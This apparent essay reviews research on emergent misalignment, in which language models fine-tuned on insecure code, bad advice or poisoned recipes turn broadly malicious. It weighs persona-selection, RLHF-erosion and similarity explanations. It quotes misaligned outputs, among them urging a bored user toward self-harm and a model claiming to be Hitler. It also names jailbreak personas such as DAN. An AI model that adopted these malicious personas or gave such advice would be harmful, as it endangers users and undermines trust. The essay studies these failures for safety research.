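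A model can sound human and be malicious, so this test can't distinguish an unfiltered model from a malicious one. Lost restraint doesn't easily explain why a model would suggest poisoning a husband. But the superficial alignment hypothesis would have fit either kind of model equally well.

The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't predict how widely the change will spread either. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data. Ordinary conversations confined most of the misalignment to prompts that looked like code, even when they were only a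 tenth of the data. OpenAI's mixing experiment was less effective at preventing misaligned answers to ordinary questions, perhaps because its good examples came from the same domain as the bad ones and didn't show the model how to behave in conversation.

Misalignment can also depend on the topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

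How far misalignment spreads may depend on how researchers train the model, even when the data is the same. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. In Vergara-Browne's terms, a higher rank generally means a longer program, so this peak between the extremes suggests that neither shorter nor longer programs always have broader effects.

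## Would seeing training as the choice of a persona have predicted both results?

On the persona view, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning makes some more likely and others less. This explains why instruction tuning generalizes, because a character who is helpful about poems is usually helpful about recipes too. It also gives a reason to expect broad misalignment from insecure code, if malice is the best explanation of the code. Someone who held the view in January 2025 could therefore have given broad misalignment a decent probability, but would still have had to guess whether training on the code would favor a malicious character or a careless programmer.

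### From simulators to personas

Knowing what sort of person is writing a text makes its next word easier to predict. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction to the persona view, uses the example of an unfinished moisturizer review, whose author is probably a woman with dry skin who reads a skincare forum. A base model has to use the same kind of clues about the author, because a company memo or a fan's post about *The Lord of the Rings* would continue quite differently.

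In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Janus's essay "Simulators" built a general account of language models on this idea. It argued that models like GPT can simulate an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions, but are not themselves any of these. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined AI as one of the three. *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) applied the argument to models trained with RLHF. On this account, ChatGPT is still a simulator, but its training has fixed it into playing one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

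Neither essay's main claim is enough to predict how much training it would take to replace that character, or what would replace it. A reader who took "fixed" seriously might even have expected the assistant character to remain after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) made the idea easier to test. They supposed that truthful authors share other traits, such as a formal style, so that a model could learn one truthful persona covering many authors and subjects. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on correct answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions. For example, knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help anyone work out whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

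Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement. A quarter of the training examples worked about as well as the full set, which suggests the model was mostly drawing on something it had already learned.

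The false-answer result resembles emergent misalignment and came earlier. On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on false answers cut truthful answers from 54 to 31 percent, while training on true ones raised them only to 59 percent, an increase well within the margin of error. So the bad behavior clearly spread on that test, but the good behavior may not have. Joshi and colleagues measured only truthfulness, though, so they didn't check whether a model trained to repeat myths would also give harmful advice, such as recommending sleeping pills to a bored user.

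They also studied where personas come from by training small models only on arithmetic. Invented authors wrote equations with symbols that each had a right meaning and a wrong one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the right meanings and others the wrong ones. If a new author had been right about three symbols, the model gave a high probability to the right answer for a fourth. In the other version, every author was right about some symbols and wrong about others. The model generalized erratically, and predicted that the most truthful new authors would answer wrongly.

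A persona generalizes cleanly only if the pretraining text contains groups of people who behave consistently across subjects. To apply this to insecure code, we would need to know what else people who write such code tend to say.

### Training examples as evidence

Marks, Lindsey and Olah stated this view most explicitly in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a year after the insecure-code result. They work at Anthropic, claim no originality, and credit Janus and several others. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character.

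The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats training examples as evidence that updates a distribution over personas. This is Bayes' rule in words. For a persona k and training data D, it gives:

P(k | D) ∝ P(k) × P(D | k)

P(k) is the persona's prior probability, or its weight before the new training. P(D | k) is the probability that the persona would have produced the data. If the examples are independent, P(D | k) is the product of the probabilities of the individual responses. We multiply P(k) by P(D | k) for every persona, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

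Suppose there are only four characters. The malicious coder intends harm in whatever it does, including writing code, while the last character is a good assistant in every way except that it sabotages programs. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Character | Gives a good answer to an ordinary request | Adds a security hole nobody asked for | Adds a security hole when asked, for a class |
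|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Careless coder | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Malicious coder | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful only in code | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The next table applies the formula to ten examples from each dataset. The instruction data updates a base model, in which helpful characters are a minority. The two code datasets update a finished assistant, whose starting weights are assumed separately rather than taken from the instruction-data result.

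| Character | Base model | After instruction data | Finished assistant | After insecure code | After educational code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 10% | 98.2% | 98.9% | Almost 0 | 98.9% |
| Careless coder | 80% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Malicious coder | 9.9% | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Harmful only in code | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.001% |

Ten good answers raise the probability of the helpful assistant from 10 percent to 98 percent. This character is helpful on every subject, so the model should become helpful even on subjects missing from the data. Hewitt's single-task experiments mostly fit this. A short Python program written in reply to a request suggests someone who does what people ask, and such a person could also explain how US states got their names. A list of chess moves doesn't suggest anyone in particular, which may be part of why chess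 training failed. The experiment with three handwritten rules fits less well, because making responses end sooner and repeat less doesn't obviously favor any character.

Insecure code has the opposite effect. A helpful assistant would hardly ever add a security hole that nobody requested, so ten in a row nearly rule out that persona. The probability of the malicious coder persona rises from one in a thousand to 99 percent. A malicious coder would also give bad advice about marriage, so the misalignment should be broad.

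All four characters would supply insecure code to a teacher who asked for it, so training on the educational data doesn't make any of them more likely to be the writer. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play, but would learn to be a bully if praised for actual bullying.

The original GPT-4o experiment came out this way, but GPT-4.1 with the educational training did give some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled that training. The persona view also fits results from a smaller model poorly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on educational code. If training selects a persona that would have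 written the code, the educational models should have given clearly fewer misaligned answers. Perhaps a model of this size is too weak to take much account of the classroom request. Evans made a similar suggestion about the original examples, that weaker models may miss what is bad about them.

### Why doesn't the narrowly harmful assistant win?

In the illustrative numbers, the assistant that is harmful only in code fits the insecure code as well as the malicious coder does, but it starts with a hundredth of the malicious coder's weight. It still has a hundredth after training, because examples that two characters fit equally well don't change the ratio of their weights.

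Evans gives this explanation himself. He told Qureshi that an assistant who sabotages Python but is ethical about everything else would have "a very weird personality" that pretraining text doesn't represent. A generally bad character has a higher prior probability, so training produces that one instead. This also answers Qureshi's objection that becoming evil in general seems a bigger change from a normal assistant than becoming evil in one respect. The change in behavior is bigger, but the resulting character is more probable given the pretraining text.

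It seems debatable how unfamiliar the narrow character is. Real wrongdoers are often selective, and an accountant who embezzles may be pleasant at dinner. A programmer who secretly sabotages code has an especially good reason to behave well in conversation, because praising Hitler would get them fired. The argument works better for fictional villains and internet trolls, who tend to be unpleasant about everything. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes the misaligned persona as a Saturday-morning cartoon villain who doesn't cleverly manipulate people to gain power. We should expect roughly this if the prior comes from how people write about evil and not from how criminals behave.

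A small difference in how well the two characters fit the training data could also outweigh the prior. A generally malicious character might sometimes insult the user or write a program that crashes. If this made the narrow character just 1 percent more likely to produce each training response, 463 examples would be enough to overcome a 100-to-1 prior against it, and the dataset had about 6,000.

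Earlier training causes a worse problem. In the run on instruction data, the narrow character, who is harmful only in code, rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, while the malicious one almost disappeared. This happened because good answers to ordinary requests are evidence against the malicious character but not the narrow one. Ten such answers would turn odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the malicious coder into odds of about 10,000 to 1 against, and OpenAI had given GPT-4o far more than ten. Good code in the earlier data would count against both characters, so it wouldn't restore the malicious coder's lead. If training weighed all the evidence exactly, the model would have stayed good outside code, as Evans originally expected.

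The persona view therefore works only if fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule loosely. Recent examples may, for instance, count for much more than older ones, which is plausible when thousands of examples of one kind arrive together at the end of training. Marks and colleagues judge a strict version of the view, in which fine-tuning amounts to updating on evidence, to be "somewhat too strong."

One of their experiments fits the strict version poorly. They wrote a user's message offering a model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and let the model continue the message. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across variants of the test, its pretrained version typically split about evenly. The result of a user's coin flip should not depend on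 the assistant's preferences, so training had changed more than the assistant's character.

Evans also told Qureshi that neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorized behaviors, and that his team doesn't have a full explanation of why this one spread. The narrow character does become more likely relative to the malicious coder when the data includes good behavior elsewhere. If the malicious coder would give a decent answer to an ordinary question half as often as the narrow character, seven ordinary conversations would erase the malicious coder's 100-to-1 lead. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar change when they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data. GPT-4o then gave hardly any misaligned answers unless the prompt resembled code.

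But training could produce much stranger characters than the one Evans called weird. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do it in the maritime industry. The pretraining text must contain very few characters who are malicious only about the sea. Training can evidently produce an improbable character when no simpler one fits the data, so a low prior makes a character less likely but doesn't rule it out.

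The formula also predicts that a dataset with harm in several domains should favor general malice, because the narrow character would need a separate exception for each domain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 percent for models trained on one domain, but the difference could be due to chance. A model trained on just code and finance reached 41 percent. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to prewritten answers, showed a small but reliable effect of combining domains.

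### Was a careless coder just as natural a guess?

Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced. In the worked example, the careless coder starts with ten times the weight of the malicious one but ends up with less, because the example assumes it adds security holes less reliably. If it added them just as reliably, it would finish with about 91 percent of the weight. We would then predict a mediocre programmer who is otherwise harmless, which is close to what Teortaxes expected.

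A good argument supports the lower figure. Careless people make all kinds of mistakes, and sometimes they make none. Across thousands of examples, the training code did what the user asked and nearly always had a security hole. Someone who looked closely at the dataset could have concluded that this was too consistent for carelessness, though people who had only heard the words "insecure code" would probably have pictured a beginner.

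The results of Joshi's arithmetic experiment make the careless coder a more plausible persona. They depend on which authors group together in the pretraining text, and insecure Python presumably appears most often in beginners' questions and old tutorials. People who post such code aren't known for extreme views such as admiration for Stalin. Nobody seems to have measured which other kinds of writing are associated with unrequested security holes, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had to guess.

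*The Persona Selection Model* suggests three kinds of people who might insert vulnerabilities into someone's code: the malicious, the subversive who want to sabotage users, and the generally sarcastic. It doesn't mention the careless. The list is reasonable for someone who knows how the experiment turned out, but some people writing it beforehand would probably have included carelessness.

The view explains the results for bad advice less well than those for bad code. Many people give wrong advice about cars because they don't know any better, and a model can write as someone who knows less than it does. Ignorance should therefore have been a plausible alternative to malice, and the misalignment should have been weaker than with code. Wang and colleagues found it was stronger. They attribute this to how they generated the datasets, so the result doesn't clearly refute the view, but a forecaster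 using the formula would probably have predicted the opposite order.

### Why are only some answers misaligned?

After ten examples of insecure code, the malicious coder in the worked example has 99 percent of the weight. After 6,000, the helpful assistant should have almost none. Yet only about a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to the main questions were misaligned.

Part of the answer is that fine-tuning doesn't pick a single winner. *The Persona Selection Model* describes the result of training as still a distribution, from which each conversation draws. The probability of a particular answer is then a weighted average over the personas:

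P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(k | question, D) × P(answer | question, k)

The weights in this average depend on the question as well as the training data, because a question is a clue about who is likely to be answering. After training on bad advice, Qwen2.5-14B never gave misaligned answers to some questions and gave them nearly half the time to others.

A malicious character might also answer a neutral question normally, as Evans pointed out. A 20 percent rate of bad answers could mean that the malicious persona has a weight of 40 percent and answers badly half the time, or that it has nearly all the weight and answers badly a fifth of the time. The two cases would call for different precautions because in the second, the model would be malicious even when its answers look fine.

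Fine-tuning also changes a model only slightly at each step, so 6,000 examples don't count as 6,000 independent pieces of evidence. This explains why misalignment grew gradually. Treating examples as evidence would also explain why new examples strengthened the effect in the original experiments but repeating old ones did not, since a repeated example adds no new evidence. However, many ordinary accounts of learning would also predict that variety helps.

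The persona view doesn't predict the 20 percent rate. With suitable weights, it could fit 2 percent or 90 percent equally well, so the observed rate is hardly evidence for or against it.

### Looking for the persona inside the model

If fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned, its activations should contain some trace of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few components, called features, from a large set (2.1 million in this case). They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they suspected that the concepts behind the misalignment had formed during pretraining.

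Researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad data, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on the test questions. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see which features caused misalignment.

The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and also to jailbreak prompts that ask a chatbot to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the datasets they examined. It rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the model was still giving no misaligned answers.

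Many of the other influential features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic descriptions of "what not to do." Different datasets activated different features. Models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. We would expect this difference on the persona view, because someone who jokingly tells people never to see a doctor is a different character from someone who quietly gives them the wrong dose.

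Models that reason in writing sometimes named the persona in that reasoning. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward versions of it for bad answers, they sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona," an "edgy persona," or "DAN," a character from a well-known jailbreak. This training gave the models only a score for each answer, with no examples of misaligned writing to imitate. The researchers took this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

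However, the evidence for a single evil character is weaker than the name "toxic persona" suggests. Adding that feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of behavior in any of the fine-tuned models. The insecure-code model had the most unusual pattern, giving less harmful advice than the others but talking more about wanting control or violating people's privacy. The features' names also come from reading examples, so a feature that responds to villains might represent hostile language in general.

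*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, the model processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected the described speaker. These differences lay along a few internal directions, together called a subspace, which were largely shared across code and three kinds of advice. About 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

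Removing these persona directions throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. In the opposite test, adding the persona directions to the original model produced more misaligned answers the more strongly they were added. Adding a random direction had no effect.

This is good evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on something it had before the harmful training. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give. The intervention may have removed its ability to portray a reckless adviser at all, which would also have prevented it from learning the narrow behavior. The random directions are also a fairly weak control, because the model may use them much less than the persona directions.

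Timing also mattered a lot. Removing the persona directions only after training reduced misalignment by about a third. So the directions seem necessary for misalignment to form, but something else may sustain much of it afterward.

The experiment also can't show that the directions come from pretraining, because Qwen2.5-14B had already been through instruction tuning. Other work makes it likely that they do. According to Marks and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found an internal direction for being an AI assistant that also exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

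These studies support the claim that training changes which characters a model tends to write as, but give much less support to the idea that it does so by treating each example as evidence about a character. In the Qwen experiments, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code with an educational request. But a step on harmless chat pushed it harder than either, which is hard to explain if the model is weighing evidence. Some researchers doubt that the effect is a change of persona at all.

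### What the view offered before February 2025

Janus, Alexander and Joshi's team had published the main ideas behind the persona view by the end of 2023. A reader could have inferred from these ideas that instruction tuning should generalize broadly and that training on harmful answers might too.

The explicit rule about what sort of character would give each response came after the surprising result, as did the list of malicious, subversive and sarcastic coders and most of the evidence from model internals. roon, who already thought in terms of personas, found the direction of the effect natural but not its size.

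The view has since helped researchers come up with new experiments. Evans told Qureshi that his team, by then thinking in terms of the assistant's character, wondered whether harmless data could make a model misaligned. They trained one on 90 facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favorite soup and a love of Wagner. Each fact is true of many people, but together they fit Hitler. If each were twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of anyone else, 30 of them would multiply the odds that the person is Hitler by about a billion.

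The trained model gave its name as Adolf Hitler. It also talked about expanding Germany, although the team had carefully kept politics out of the data. *LLMs roleplay characters* lists less sinister cases, including a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names and a count of 38 states have little in common except that someone in the nineteenth century might have written both.

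## Can both results be explained without personas?

Researchers can explain both results without supposing that training selects a character, but every account that explains much still has to include something that links good or bad behavior across subjects. Fine-tuning might undo earlier alignment training, or a broad change might be easier to learn than a narrow one. Bad behavior might also spread to prompts that resemble the training data. Or perhaps nobody can predict how training generalizes, in which case some surprise was always likely.

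### Did the insecure code undo earlier training?

A *Nature* referee wrote that training on insecure code "seems to be undoing RLHF or exploiting its brittleness." If OpenAI's training made GPT-4o behave well on every subject by changing something that all subjects share, damaging that shared part would affect its behavior on every subject too. Someone who knew that good behavior spreads across subjects could therefore have expected its loss to spread as well.

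The dramatic version of the idea is the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's malicious double in Nintendo's games. A model that learns to play a good character also learns what that character's opposite would be like, so a small push might turn one into the other. In the modest version, the alignment training wears away and the model goes back to behaving as it did before. A reversed model should act like a villain, whereas one that has only lost its alignment training should produce the usual mixture of things that people write online.

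Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argued for erosion after comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and that model after training on insecure code. The instruction-tuned model assigned very low probability to the words of an answer in which the AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The other two assigned them similar and much higher probabilities. After "I wish I could," the instruction-tuned model favored words like "help," while the other two spread probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase."

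Giordani also looked for erosion in the models' activations. For each layer, he averaged the activations of the base and instruction-tuned models on insecure code and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(instruction-tuned) − mean(base)

The direction v represents what instruction tuning changed. The misaligned model's position along v matched the instruction-tuned model's in the early layers, but drifted back towards the base model's in deeper layers.

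This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models were processing insecure code, which the misaligned model had just learned to write, so the drift may have more to do with code than with morals. Measuring along one direction also can't detect movement in any other, so the model could have both lost some of its alignment training and acquired something new.

A separate comparison gives a better reason to expect broad damage. Giordani found that instruction tuning had changed the model's activations on toxic conversations mainly along one direction, which closely matched the second most important direction of change for insecure code. If the same mechanism restrains both toxic conversation and insecure code, weakening it for code would also weaken it in conversation. Such a mechanism would be much like the single direction for refusal, and it would explain the broad damage without a persona.

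An explanation based on erosion also has to account for the educational control, which changed the user's request but kept the same code, and caused almost no misalignment in GPT-4o. Giordani calculated how each example would adjust the instruction-tuned model's weights. Examples from the same dataset tended to push the weights in similar directions, while insecure and educational examples often pushed them in unrelated or opposite ones. So the user's request changes what the model learns from identical code.

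It is less clear whether the two datasets push in opposite directions. Before comparing the adjustments, Giordani subtracted an average from them, apparently taken over both datasets. Subtracting a shared average can make a modest difference look like opposition. For example, 5 and 7 are both positive, but subtracting their average turns them into −1 and 1.

### Models with little or nothing to undo

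A base model provides a direct test because it has had no alignment training. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers even more often than the instruction-tuned version did in the same evaluation.

The referee objected that this test, which hid each question inside a programming task, was too close to the training data. In the replies published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers gave examples of answers unrelated to security holes, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves. They had also required answers to be much more coherent than usual, and had checked by hand that most of the remaining bad answers contained more than insecure code.

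In conference slides, Evans and his coauthors report that the base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58.2 percent of the time when it was labeled "Assistant" in the conversation, but only 5.6 percent when it was labeled "User_2." For the base model trained on secure code, the figures were 2.6 and 1.6 percent.

The secure-code figures are evidence against the erosion explanation. If a misaligned model has only reverted to a base model, then a base model given harmless training should behave about as badly, but the one trained on secure code didn't. The secure code may have taught it some good behavior, but erosion doesn't explain why a narrow dataset would have a broad good effect either.

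The effect of the labels is easier to explain with personas. During pretraining, the model presumably learned to associate the word "Assistant" with a particular kind of speaker, and training on insecure code may have changed what that speaker is like. The higher rate could also come from a closer match with the training format.

The "helpful-only" GPT-4o is a test of a narrower claim, that emergent misalignment comes from losing safety training. OpenAI made this model by removing safety-related requests and refusals from its training data, then rewarding it for answering every query. Before it was trained on wrong answers, Wang and colleagues scored it as 7 percent misaligned because of a few specific problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Training on wrong answers still made it broadly misaligned, so the effect doesn't require refusal training. But this model had learned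 to be a useful assistant, and the new training could erode that, so the base model is the better test.

Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the average correlation between the two sets of harmlessness scores was 0.30. Squaring this gives 0.09, so the pretrained scores account for only about 9 percent of the variation in the misaligned models' scores. All seven misaligned models also scored significantly differently from the pretrained model. These results suggest that the misaligned models still somewhat resembled the base models but had not reverted to them.

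Erosion may still contribute in GPT-4o, whose good behavior was evidently fragile, but it can't be the whole cause because models with nothing to erode also become misaligned. The Waluigi effect can't fully explain the results either, because nobody had trained the base model to play a good character. It could still apply if the base model learned about helpful assistants and their evil opposites from pretraining text, but that would be a persona explanation.

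Both versions start with a model that is already helpful on every subject and explain how it might stop being helpful. They don't explain why good behavior spread to every subject.

### Is the broad change easier to learn?

Fine-tuning reduces a model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the training responses, and many different changes to the weights would do that. If giving harmful answers on any topic takes a smaller change than giving them only about medicine, training will probably produce the broader behavior. The same reasoning applies to instruction tuning, because helping with any request is simpler than helping only with the kinds of request in the dataset.

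To compare the two solutions, researchers needed a model that was misaligned on only one subject. Such a model was surprisingly hard to make, as Turner and Soligo explain in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and 40 percent of general ones. They tried adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When about a twelfth was bad, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model hardly ever gave bad medical advice either.

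They succeeded by penalizing the model directly for changing on other subjects:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty sometimes produced a model that only seemed to limit its misalignment to medical questions. When the researchers scaled up the changes fine-tuning had made to its weights, broad misalignment appeared, so the model had learned it but the penalty had kept it small.

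They then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways.

**Efficiency** is how well a solution fits the training data for its size. The researchers scaled each set of weight changes up and down and measured the loss at each size. The broad solution had a lower loss, even when each solution was at its best size.

**Stability** is how well a solution survives random damage. They replaced the learned weights x with

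x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to mix in. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.

**Influence on pretraining text** is how much a solution of a given size changes the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining data. The broad solution changed these predictions more than the narrow one did, which suggests it uses a distinction that matters in a lot of human writing.

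The researchers also took a narrow model and kept training it on bad medical advice without the penalty, and it became broadly misaligned. This is the most convincing of their results because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines efficiency or stability. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

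### Why would evil help with medical questions?

The broad solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because the broad and narrow models both give bad medical advice, and the training data never rewards a model for behaving badly on any other topic.

One of the researchers suggested an explanation in the comments on the write-up. A narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and it may sometimes get this wrong. The loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it, so even a rare bad miss can raise the average loss considerably. If a broadly bad model always gives the harmful token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. A narrow model might give 0.7 in nine cases out of ten, but 0.001 when it misclassifies a medical question. Its average probability is higher, at 0.63, but so is its average loss, at 1.01.

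Another commenter doubted this, since models are very good at recognizing medical questions. A model that was unsure could also treat a question as medical, which wouldn't lead it to say it would invite Hitler to dinner. A third commenter thought that changing a model's general personality is easier than teaching it a conditional rule, such as giving good answers only to users who supply a password.

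However, models do learn conditions without a penalty. The poetry-trained model in Hewitt's experiments learned to write verse without answering everything in verse, and Dubiński's team made GPT-4o malicious mainly about the sea. So broad solutions aren't always easier. Which solution is easier seems to depend on which distinctions the model already makes. Why badness should be such a convenient distinction is what Turner and Soligo call a remaining question.

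The order in which models learn also complicates the account. If broad malice were the easiest way to write insecure code, the two should appear together. In the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, the misalignment came later, and they could usually stop training before it appeared and keep over 90 percent of the task performance. Where they couldn't save the model partway through training, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment with little loss of task performance. Training may still settle on the broad solution because it fits slightly better, even if a narrower one comes first. Training on insecure code may also have different effects from training on bad medical advice.

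The educational control is compatible with this account. GPT-4o would presumably write insecure code for a security class anyway, so training on those examples requires little change to the model, and becoming malicious wouldn't help it predict them. The base-model result is also compatible if pretraining makes the broad solution easy, but the comparison of narrow and broad solutions used a chat model.

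None of this predicts the outcome in advance, because researchers can measure efficiency and stability only after training both models. In a talk on the work, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo says of the measures, "We don't validate them for prediction." Soligo adds that they lack a strong theoretical basis and that the team ran no pretraining experiments to support its ideas about pretraining.

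### Does misalignment spread by similarity?

All trained models respond to new inputs partly according to how much those inputs resemble the training data. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is an ordinary case of this and can be explained without an evil persona.

They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they ran a chat model on these prompts and on the prompts from a harmful dataset, and recorded its activations in a middle layer. They averaged the activations for the training prompts to get a central point μ. The distance of a new prompt with activations x is

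d = 1 − (x · μ) / (|x| |μ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between x and μ, so d is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

After the harmful training, another language model scored each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 means that evilness always fell as distance rose. In the same models before harmful training, the correlation was about −0.07, so the closer prompts weren't just ones that always get bad answers.

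The figure of −0.73 makes individual prompts seem more predictable than they are. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 neighbors, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. For three datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which could itself lead to worse answers.

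Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent when the researchers changed the data's format, which supports the same account. One dataset in those experiments consisted of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. An earlier experimenter had found that training on such tastes could cause emergent misalignment.

Li and colleagues also dispute that different harmful datasets move a model in one common direction. Soligo said in a talk that insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice produce nearly the same direction, with similarities above 0.8. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. If the direction were shared, removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice should have made it behave better,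 but its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

This weakens any explanation that relies on one universal direction for evil, including some versions of the persona view. A model could still have several harmful characters with different internal representations.

### The argument against personas

To test the persona view more directly, Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil, either by an instruction or by eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if harmful training had given a model an evil persona, it should behave like a model asked to play one.

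The trained models were more evil on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. Models told to be evil (−0.08) and models shown evil examples (0.43) did not follow this pattern.

The four models told to be evil differed widely around their average, though. Olmo's value was −0.66, almost the same as after insecure-code training, while Gemma's was 0.69. These two models account for most of the variation.

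The comparison counts against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere. But in the version of the persona view that Marks and colleagues defend, the probability of each character depends on the question. A prompt that resembles the training data could cue the malicious character, and misalignment would then fall as prompts became less similar to that data, as Li and colleagues observed.

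### Where is not the same as whether

Knowing which prompts will draw the worst answers isn't enough to predict whether a model will become malicious at all. Li's distance depends only on the prompts, and the secure-code dataset has essentially the same kinds of coding requests as the insecure one. The distances calculated before training would be almost the same for both datasets, yet only the insecure code causes broad misalignment.

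The educational control poses a similar difficulty, and Li and colleagues didn't test it. Its prompts are worded differently, so the distances would change somewhat, but the measure gives no reason to expect misalignment to almost disappear from answers to ordinary questions. Similarity does help explain why some misalignment returned in GPT-4.1 when the questions came inside a message about preparing class materials.

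Zhang and colleagues offer a more complete explanation, in which the training responses determine how a model's behavior changes and the prompts determine where the change appears. Prompt activations from before the harmful training explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later harmlessness scores. The prompts can't explain everything, because different harmful datasets affected the same questions to different degrees.

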